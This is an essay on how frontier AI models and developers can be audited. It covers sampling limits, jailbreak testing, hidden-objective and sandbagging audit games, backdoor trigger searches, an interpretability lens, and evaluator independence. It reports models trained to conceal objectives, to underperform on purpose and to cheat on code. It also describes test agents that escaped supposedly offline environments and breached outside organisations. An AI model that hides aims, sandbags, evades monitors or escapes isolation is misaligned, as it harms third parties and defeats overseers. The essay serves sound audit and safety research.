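The effectiveness of a model's safeguards also depends on the controls around the model. Brundage and colleagues point out that someone who steals the weights can run the model without the protections in the public product. An auditor who has time to examine only the safeguards or the security of the weights should therefore usually choose the weights.

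### Where the usual audit steps fail

An auditor assesses an access rule by comparing its design with the objective, testing some cases, and extending the result to the whole period. Each of these steps is much harder for a model's behaviour.

An examiner needs a specification to judge a control's design. A company can write a policy on what its model should refuse, but training only makes the model more likely to follow the policy and doesn't produce a set of rules that an examiner could inspect. The policy can also be unclear about particular cases. For example, "Refuse to help with dangerous pathogens" doesn't specify whether the model should explain to a nursing student how laboratories grow bacteria, so two competent testers may disagree about whether an answer is a failure.

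Tests also cover very few of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible requests of 20 words. An access rule has countless possible inputs too, but it sorts them into a few classes, such as requests to copy the weights that have a second approval and those that don't. A tester who tries one case from each class learns how the rule treats the rest. Nobody knows how to divide a model's inputs this way, because a model that refuses a question may answer it in another language or inside a short story.

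Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes good behaviour during an audit weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

A developer can make an audit result out of date without changing the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues call such changes "configuration drift". A model's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, the filters around it, the sources it searches, the tools it can use, and the rules that decide which of several models answers a request. An auditor can read a change to a company's access rules and work out which earlier results it affects, but after a change to a model or its instructions, nobody can tell which earlier test results still hold without running the tests again.

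### What a clean sample is worth

Suppose 5 per cent of a company's grants of access to its model weights lack an approval. If an auditor draws 60 of several thousand grants at random, the chance that all 60 were approved is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent. Finding no unapproved grants in the sample is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 5 per cent. This works because every grant had the same chance of selection and the grants don't change in response to the audit.

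Even for access controls, a sample with no failures may not give a customer enough assurance. In the invented example of the developer with 140 recorded exports, the examiner checked 25. If seven of the 140 had lacked a second approval, he would have missed all seven about 24 per cent of the time. If only one had lacked it, he would have missed it 82 per cent of the time, and a thief may need only one copy. He would do better to have a script compare all 140 exports with the approval records, which takes little effort when both are in logs.

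Suppose testers attack a safeguard 1,000 times and it stops every attack. If a share *p* of such attacks would succeed, the chance of stopping all 1,000 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about three in 1,000 such attacks would succeed.

But the bound holds only if the tests were independent, and only for attacks drawn the same way as the tests. Testers often think of a few methods and reword each many times. If they used 20 methods with 50 wordings each, and success depends on the method alone, they have effectively run only 20 tests. The upper bound is then about 14 per cent.

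The bound also gives less assurance against an attacker who keeps trying. If 0.3 per cent of attacks succeed, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random. They study the safeguard, drop what fails and repeat what works, and they can share a reliable method once they find one. The universal jailbreaks reported by the UK AI Security Institute are methods of this kind. If a safeguard is vulnerable to such a method, its average failure rate over a tester's list of attacks hardly matters.

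### What auditors find when someone has planted a secret

Researchers can measure auditors' skill by giving them a model with a planted flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to believe that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, such as a bias toward chocolate in recipes, and to satisfy those biases while concealing that it was doing so. Four human teams that didn't know about the flaw then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

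Three out of four is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate. Human auditors also can't play the same game twice, since they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes getting around this by having AI agents play the game many times. A single agent found the objective in only 13 per cent of attempts, and tended to get stuck on an early guess. To counter this, Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent.

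Anthropic reports that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and a search of the model's training data were key to winning. Ordinary customers have access to neither. Anthropic also developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so their success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

A third kind of agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in other models. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read. An audit firm would have to budget for that reading, which is probably the slowest part of the work.

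Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on many more models. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to train in each behaviour and two methods to train the models not to confess, and the combinations gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. This is a generous standard, because an examiner can't give a bank ten guesses.

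| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second AI writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| The same help in getting the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| The same help in starting the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| An internal adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

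The most successful tools did not need access to the model's internals. Tools that did use the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models with stronger training against confession, these tools made the agent perform slightly worse. The hardest models had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. The average success rate on them was 22 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

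This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that interpretability was key, but the two experiments used different models, and AuditBench's agent couldn't search the training data. An auditor negotiating access should probably ask for both the training data and the weights, since nobody can tell in advance which will help. Within AuditBench, tools for reading a model's internals helped in some cases and not in others. One such tool helped the agent discover a hidden hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. None helped with a model that gave only praise to Anthropic's researchers, but getting the model to write users' messages exposed the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version.

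Agents sometimes drew the wrong conclusion even when they had the evidence. One planted behaviour made a model increasingly excitable during a conversation. The automated tester's summaries described this directly, but agents still mistook it for flattery. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and stronger agents may well do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a flaw planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that arises on its own.

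At these rates, a clean result may mean little. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a method that would find it 42 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 6 per cent. With a method that would find it 95 per cent of the time, the chance would fall to about half a per cent.

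Real audit methods raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind game with five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. The auditors classified only one model correctly and suspected all three honest ones. When they were allowed to train the models further, they classified two correctly. Calling all five honest would have got three right. The game used one team of auditors and models designed to fool them, so Taylor and colleagues claim no statistical guarantees. But an examiner who relied on such methods could easily have issued an adverse conclusion on a sound model and a clean one on a deceptive model.

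Developers can use the same kind of game to check their own procedures. Anthropic ran a light version of its pre-release audit on two harmless models and three that it had trained to sabotage its internal work, without telling the auditor which were which. It hadn't trained those three to avoid detection, so success would show only that the audit works in basic cases. An outside auditor could reasonably ask any developer for results from a test like this before relying on its internal audit.

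### Searching for backdoors

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, sets it off. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to search for it among all the inputs the model might receive.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six models whose weights anyone can download. One method repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as the next input, in the hope that the model will produce its own backdoor trigger. Across all the models, this method found a trigger in about 2 per cent of iterations, compared with just under 1 per cent for repeating the same prompt. On clean models, the feedback method raised two false alarms in 1,185 iterations, and repeating the prompt raised none in 1,200.

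Even a rate of 2 per cent is useful, because an auditor can easily run many iterations. If they were independent, about 140 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding a trigger. But 2 per cent is an average, and the results varied widely. The feedback method found a trigger in 7 per cent of iterations on one model, while in one of the experiments 200 iterations found nothing on a model with a planted backdoor, so an auditor who stopped there would have wrongly reported it as clean.

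Even a successful search may leave the auditor with an incomplete finding. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a search for inputs that set off harmful answers. Most of the inputs it found looked like garbled strings of characters and had little relation to the triggers the researchers had planted. Yet on 712 harmful questions, the garbled triggers worked almost as often as the planted ones, and on some models more often. An auditor with such a result could properly report that the model has a serious fault, but couldn't tell a developer investigating a suspected saboteur what the real trigger is, who might know it, or whether someone planted it deliberately.

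Other methods try to detect a backdoor when someone uses it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared how well several of them separate triggered inputs from ordinary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Once a model had thoroughly learned a simple trigger, all the methods scored above 0.94. Methods that look for unusual patterns in the model's internal activity had more difficulty with a trigger that depended on context. The paper's own method doesn't rely on those patterns, and it achieved perfect detection on a model designed to evade methods that do.

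These are good scores, but a detector like this is more useful to the developer as a permanent alarm than to an auditor as a test. It can recognise a triggered input only when one arrives, and none may arrive during the audit. When triggered inputs are very rare, even a good detector also produces far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose it catches every triggered request and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If one request in a million contains the trigger, the company has to look through about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

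### What a view inside the model adds

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, describes a new way to read some of a model's internal activity. A model converts text into long lists of numbers and changes those numbers from layer to layer until it produces the next word. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the technique averages over 1,000 varied texts to find the pattern of numbers that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. Researchers can then compare the numbers at any point with these patterns to get a ranked list of words for concepts that the model is in a position to talk about, even if it never mentions them. The tool is called the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, which measures how small changes in the numbers affect the output.

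Researchers tried the lens on the model with a hidden objective from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. They asked it questions such as what 17 times 23 is, and applied the lens just before it answered. The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the lens's top 25, though the questions concerned neither. Neither word ever appeared in a similar model without the hidden objective. An older, simpler lens showed neither word in the model with the objective.

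In a second test, the researchers used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When they gave it ordinary requests for code, the lens displayed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its answers. Safety training weakened this signal in a later version but did not remove it. This finding is valuable for an audit because the developer might otherwise believe that the training had solved the problem. The lens showed no warning signs on requests unrelated to code.

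The lens can therefore show an auditor a sign of trouble on a harmless question, which tests of behaviour can't. It also takes fairly little computation, since the researchers calculate the patterns once for each layer and can then use them on any text. But they knew both secrets when they chose which words to count. An auditor who doesn't know the secret would see "reward" and "bias" among 20 or so ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant", and might not find them suspicious in a model that often talks about AI.

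Gurnee and colleagues describe several other limits. The lens covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary can express in a single unit, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. Some of its lists make no sense to anyone. It also doesn't show how the listed concepts relate, so "fraud" could mean that a model is planning a fraud or has noticed one. In one case, the lens showed "fraud" and "fake" because the model had correctly recognised false search results as an attack.

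The most serious limit for an auditor is that the lens can read only one part of a model, and Anthropic itself writes that this part isn't involved in most of what a language model does. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a sufficiently practised bad habit might run outside it, much as a driver changes gear without thinking. So while an alarming list of words is a good reason to investigate, a reassuring list isn't enough evidence to support an opinion that the model has no hidden aims.

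### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer supports. At higher levels, auditors get more access and must rely less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors assume | What deception they could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | That most of what the company tells them is true | No deliberate concealment |
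| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Cherry-picked results, but no long-running cover-up |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large secret training runs |
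| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks built into the hardware, surprise inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has invented an evasion technique unknown to the designers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The wording resembles an accountant's limited assurance, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some professions wouldn't call such work an audit. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They also try to find out whether the model hides its abilities, though the results of the sandbagging game suggest this step could mislead them.

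Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. AAL-3 requires "compute accounting", which means tracking a company's computing power closely enough to rule out large secret training runs. They call this technically challenging. AAL-3 also requires giving auditors access to nearly everything without creating a new route for theft. Researchers had tried secure environments for this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in production. AAL-4 adds logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering.

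The organisations needed for AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits are also missing. AAL-3 needs several accredited auditors and an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself, and AAL-4 would probably need governments. The paper suggests that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but calls both dates uncertain.

The scale is a clear improvement on the word "audited" alone because it shows what the auditors took on trust, but it mainly measures protection against a dishonest company. An honest developer could open every record and pass at AAL-4 without anyone knowing whether its model contains a backdoor. Brundage and colleagues partly acknowledge this by listing unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3. A report that gives an assurance level should therefore state separately how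 well the auditors could judge the model's behaviour.

### What an examiner can still report

Suppose an insurer wants assurance that a developer's chatbot won't help anyone culture a dangerous pathogen. No examiner could honestly give reasonable assurance of that today, but there are several alternatives.

He could ask the developer to make narrower claims, such as that from March to August the classifier screened all traffic, that only eight named people could change it, and that the version released on 1 March stopped all 1,000 attacks in a described set. An examiner can test each of these. But the insurer asked about pathogens, and a hurried reader will mistake three good answers about a classifier for an answer to that question. The claim about attacks becomes more useful if it describes the attackers. An insurer learns more from "Four experienced testers found no way through in 40 hours"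 than from a percentage, although nobody knows how long a determined criminal would persist.

Limited assurance suits cases where good evidence exists but gathering all of it would cost too much. With a poorly understood model, even a great deal of evidence may not show whether the controls work. If 1,000 tests can't represent what attackers will do, neither can 100. The usual conclusion of a limited assurance report, that "nothing came to our attention," would be true of almost any safeguard that nobody had attacked very hard. Accounting standards also don't allow an examiner to give limited assurance when the criteria are too subjective for a higher level of assurance.

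Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and want the findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For the chatbot, the examiner might write that his conclusion applies only while the developer keeps the same model, classifier threshold and tools. This is honest, and it stops the developer from advertising an old result for a new system. But the conditions are hard to write. If they cover every change, the report may be void within days of its release. If they cover only "material" changes, someone has to decide whether a reworded instruction is material when nobody can reliably predict its effect.

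Someone also has to notice the change, which is the argument for continuous monitoring. Software can record each change to a filter or a tool and alert the auditor when a setting leaves the agreed range. This works very well for settings but less well for behaviour, because the software can report only the failures it has been set up to detect. The developer also usually runs the machines that produce the records, so at the lower assurance levels the auditor depends on the developer not to tamper with those records.

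An examiner who can't judge the model can assume the worst about it and check whether the controls around it would still work. For an AI agent that writes code inside the company, he would assume that the agent will try to steal the weights, then test whether its account can reach them, whether it can send data out, and whether a person must approve its changes. This is probably the best approach available for agents, and it lets him use ordinary audit methods without knowing what the agent is thinking. It still requires careful testing, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from one another.

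The approach helps much less with the insurer's question. When the harm lies in the answer itself, server security can't separate a dangerous answer from a harmless one. The developer can restrict who uses the product, limit the number of requests and keep records for the police, and an examiner can check all of these measures. But another model or a person still has to decide which answers to block, and no company can have people read every answer.

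A safety case could bring these pieces together. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and safety-critical industries already rely on it. The developer starts with the main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. For the chatbot, the smaller claims might be that:

- every request passes through the classifier
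- the classifier stops skilled attackers
- the company quickly notices and bans people who keep trying
- nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the classifier
- the company repeats its tests after every relevant change

An examiner could test most of these claims with ordinary methods, then identify the claim about skilled attackers as the one the argument depends on and the evidence supports least. This is an advantage over a long list of controls, where a weak item is easy to miss among strong ones. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check most or all of a company's safety case at AAL-2 and every material part at AAL-3. They also want researchers to develop a safety and security case for a whole company.

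Confidence in such an argument falls quickly as claims are added, though. An examiner who is 95 per cent sure of each of the five claims should be only about 77 per cent sure that all five are true, if the claims are independent. The developer also writes the argument, which can be persuasive and still omit the route that an attacker will use. The claims above don't cover customers who run their own adjusted versions of the model, for instance. Examiners are trained to check the evidence for the claims in front of them, and may not notice that one is missing.

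Finally, the examiner can decline to reach a conclusion. If the developer could supply evidence but refuses, the examiner can go further and draw an adverse inference, as Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do when a company denies access without an adequate reason. That would be unfair if nobody could produce the evidence, so the report should instead state that current methods can't settle the question, and describe what the testers tried and how far they got. The insurer could then exclude the risk, charge more for it or ask for stronger controls elsewhere.

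If an examiner declines to give an opinion, few developers will pay for the report, and some will look for an examiner who is easier to satisfy. Declining can also become an excuse for not hiring anyone able to test the safeguard. A divided report avoids some of these problems. The examiner gives an opinion on the access rules, the logs and the classifier's coverage, and states next to it, on the first page, that the opinion does not cover whether the safeguards would defeat a skilled attacker.

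## Who pays, admits and supervises the specialists, and are there enough of them?

A developer can look for a lenient specialist as easily as for a lenient examiner. It usually chooses who tests its models, often pays for the work, and decides what the tester may see. Accountants who go easy on a client risk losing their licences, but few specialists have a licence, so their main professional risk may be displeasing the client.

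Evaluators, the specialists who test models and the safety practices around them, have described this pressure to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember behind the state's new laws on AI auditors. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, they tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She asks what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts. She doesn't name the evaluators, who probably wouldn't want her to, so nobody can check the account.

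The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides firmer evidence. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last one, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, so a client's fee can't explain its caution, but its work depends on access that only the companies can give.

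Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. AI evaluators have even less bargaining power than the rating agencies had, because developers in most places can release a model without any outside evaluation. Bond sellers needed a rating from some agency, since many investors would buy only rated bonds. Inaccurate ratings also came to light when borrowers stopped paying, whereas a weak safeguard may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

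Accountants also depend on their clients' fees, and a licence doesn't guarantee careful work. The AICPA has had to warn its peer reviewers about copied SOC 2 engagements. But a peer reviewer can inspect the accountant's file and give the firm a bad grade, while nobody has comparable power over an evaluator.

### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators inside AI companies. By October, more than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the minimum conditions for independence, the first three listed below. The others come from Reuters and Jefferson Public Radio.

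- No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator.
- Evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with these companies.
- No payment or other reward depends on what the evaluator finds.
- The evaluator has full editorial control, and discloses and reduces its conflicts of interest.
- The company admits several evaluation groups and gives each the same access as its own safety staff.
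- Evaluators have protection from retaliation.

The ban on other business would exclude many of the large firms that could supply staff quickly. On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. If that business is "significant", Accenture doesn't meet the evaluators' conditions.

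Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models. That is probably true, but Accenture gained much of that knowledge by helping businesses adopt AI, including Anthropic's. A consultant who finds a serious flaw in Claude would be criticising a product that her firm helps clients use. The conflict of interest would be smaller if Accenture evaluated a developer whose models it didn't work with, though such a developer may be hard to find.

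### Who should pay

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool money to pay evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea and says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. For now, Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly because it considers the work urgent.

Cost shouldn't be an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels, costs about $300,000 to $600,000 and one at AAL-2 costs $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Yearly AAL-2 audits of five developers might therefore cost a pool $5 million to $10 million, very little for companies that spend billions on computing.

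Deciding who controls the pool is harder. If the developer still chose its evaluator and a common fund paid the bill, a lenient evaluator would be just as likely to be rehired as if the developer paid directly. Pooling helps only if someone else also chooses the evaluator, as the California report of November 2026 suggested officials might do. Even then, the developer could hinder an evaluator it didn't want by supplying documents late, so the evaluator would need a right of access and someone to enforce it quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for such disputes.

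AAL-3 would require payment from a source other than the audited company. AAL-2 would allow the company to pay, but would call for evaluators to have varied sources of revenue, publish their terms of engagement and observe cooling-off periods between jobs in the industry and in auditing. Varied revenue is a useful safeguard for a large accounting firm, but it is hard for an evaluator of frontier models to achieve because there are only about five potential clients, and they all prefer to reveal as little as possible.

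Philanthropy is the other main alternative, and most evaluators are nonprofits. It removes the client's fee, but some critics still object. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers and often worry about AI. AVERI, an institute Miles Brundage founded to promote audits, has received donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives.

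These ties don't all matter equally. A fee from the company being examined gives an evaluator a reason to please it, while a belief that AI is dangerous is more likely to make her look for faults, which can also lead to an unfair report. But the field is small, and a rule against every friendship, former job or shared belief would exclude most of the people who know how to do the work. It seems better to forbid financial ties to the company and require evaluators to disclose the rest.

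### Who decides what the public may read

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 12 September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have editorial independence. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

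Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but didn't seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

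Anthropic's distinction is understandable, because a newcomer is more likely to misread an internal document or reveal a secret by accident. But a new firm needs its first report to build a reputation, and would find it hardest to refuse a request for changes. Brundage and colleagues propose a period for correcting factual errors, which would address the risk of a newcomer's mistakes without giving Anthropic a veto.

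Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some details. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, advises them to report uncertainty, limitations and possible errors, but to keep back details that could enable misuse or spoil the evaluation. For example, a report on the protection of model weights shouldn't reveal which backup server lacks a second approval. But the details a company calls trade secrets may be the ones a reader needs to judge the risk, so the company and the evaluator can disagree in good faith about what to cut.

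Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt. In its recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR stated that it had worked under an unpaid agreement, that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and that METR had approved the final text. Readers who know this can weigh the summary accordingly, but they can't tell what it would have contained without Anthropic's review. Disclosure therefore works better when someone without a stake, such as a regulator, also gets the version written before that review.

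Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that other evaluators can judge their quality. This would also discourage careless work, because an evaluator who expects rivals to read her methods has a reason to do more than run the usual tests. Sharing works less well in security, where rivals may not be allowed to see the evidence.

### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators have worked on nearly finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it. The argument is right, although Apollo had an interest in making it because it had been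 taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. A tester who can only query a finished model can't find out whether engineers bypass the approval rule when they are in a hurry.

Anthropic promised embedded evaluators access "comparable to an employee's". They would watch models in training, talk to staff and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged similar access. By late November, the two companies had made these arrangements:

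| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Size | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | Not given | Anthropic pays; the rules on access and reporting were unsettled in September |
| METR | Anthropic | Research, safety practices and risk | Six people | METR was to use its own funding, according to talks in September |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two public reports; OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed |
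| METR | OpenAI | Bad behaviour by models in its largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | METR sets priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Not given | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

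OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the access falls well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and may speak only to certain people. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and METR's survey of misbehaviour is narrower than the one it proposed. The protection of model weights isn't among the subjects either, so a bank would learn little from the reports about whether someone could steal them.

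Apollo's terms are better than the general criticism suggests. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. The need for independent proof isn't unusual, since auditors also look for evidence beyond what people tell them, but OpenAI's power to withhold confirmation is more troubling. If an engineer told Apollo that his team had ignored an alarm, and the log no longer existed, OpenAI could decline to confirm his account. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and that this limited Apollo's conclusions.

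Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. According to thezvi, all three had worked closely on the METR investigation and think the November arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They have a grievance against the company, but they also know what evaluators had been asking for. Whichever account is correct, engineers who have heard both may tell evaluators less.

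To prevent leaks, companies have discussed having their own employees observe the evaluators at work. That would probably protect some secrets, but few employees would criticise their manager in front of a colleague. The company could instead check what the evaluators take out of the building and let them interview staff in private.

Embedding can also weaken independence because people who share an office for months tend to adopt the same assumptions. An evaluator who eats lunch with the security team may start giving it the benefit of the doubt. Banks have a similar problem with resident examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs notes that large banks get teams of examiners whose staff rotate, and he doubts that six people from METR can audit a frontier developer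 at all. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with what employees produce. Six people could still audit one subject well, such as every export of the weights over six months, if they didn't also try to cover everything else.

A company would find it harder to reward the most agreeable evaluator if several had equal access. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects developers to use more than one evaluator at a time. But OpenAI gave its four evaluators four different subjects, so if one is too lenient, the others are unlikely to notice. Giving two teams the same important question and the same evidence would be more informative but also more expensive.

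Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. This brings embedded evaluation close to an assurance engagement. An accountant could use such a report as evidence more easily than a general account of what the evaluators noticed, as long as the evaluators, and not just the company, help choose which claims to test.

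### When a security test reaches outsiders

Evaluators and their clients can also do harm during a test. In 2026, models in cybersecurity tests at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic's models reached the open internet from test environments that should have been offline, and then got into real systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes the tests as misconfigured and dates them back to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July.

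OpenAI said its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the setup that ChatGPT customers use. Anthropic said the behaviour was unlikely to appear in ordinary use. Both statements are relevant to customers, but they don't help an organisation whose systems a model entered during a test. That organisation would want to know who had checked the isolation beforehand and why nobody stopped the model sooner.

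The tester and the client can agree on limits, as they would for a penetration test, but a model that carries out the attack can exceed them. Someone who didn't build the test environment should therefore check before the run that nothing can get out. Otherwise, if a specialist runs her test on the client's machines, each side may assume that the other has closed the outside connection. The tester and the client should also name in the contract one person with the authority to stop the test, and specify who warns an affected outsider and how soon.

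METR is investigating the Anthropic breaches and has also accepted a place inside the company. It may well do both jobs honestly, but it would be sensible for another group to review the investigation. Anthropic is unlikely to choose a reviewer that would embarrass it.

### Who would accredit and inspect the specialists

Brundage and colleagues want the people who evaluate AI to establish a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program, with tiers of certification and endorsements for specialities. A team might be endorsed to test model safeguards at AAL-2 but not to inspect a data centre, and a customer could see that before relying on its report. Endorsements would fit AI security better than a single licence because few people know both subjects. They would also help an examiner find a specialist for one part of an engagement.

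The scheme's value would depend on how it tested people. If it accepted degrees and job titles, it would have the same weakness as existing certificates. A practical test could require a team to find planted flaws, but the people who know enough to plant good ones mostly work for evaluators and developers. They would be judging their friends, competitors or future employers. In written tests, using examiners from several organisations and hiding candidates' names from them could reduce that problem. Hiding identities would be harder in a live test, where examiners may recognise a well-known tester by her methods.

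Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit to audit the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after frauds at Enron and other companies discredited a system in which accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. It inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can bar them from auditing those companies. The AI body would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke auditors' accreditation. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive unredacted audit reports.

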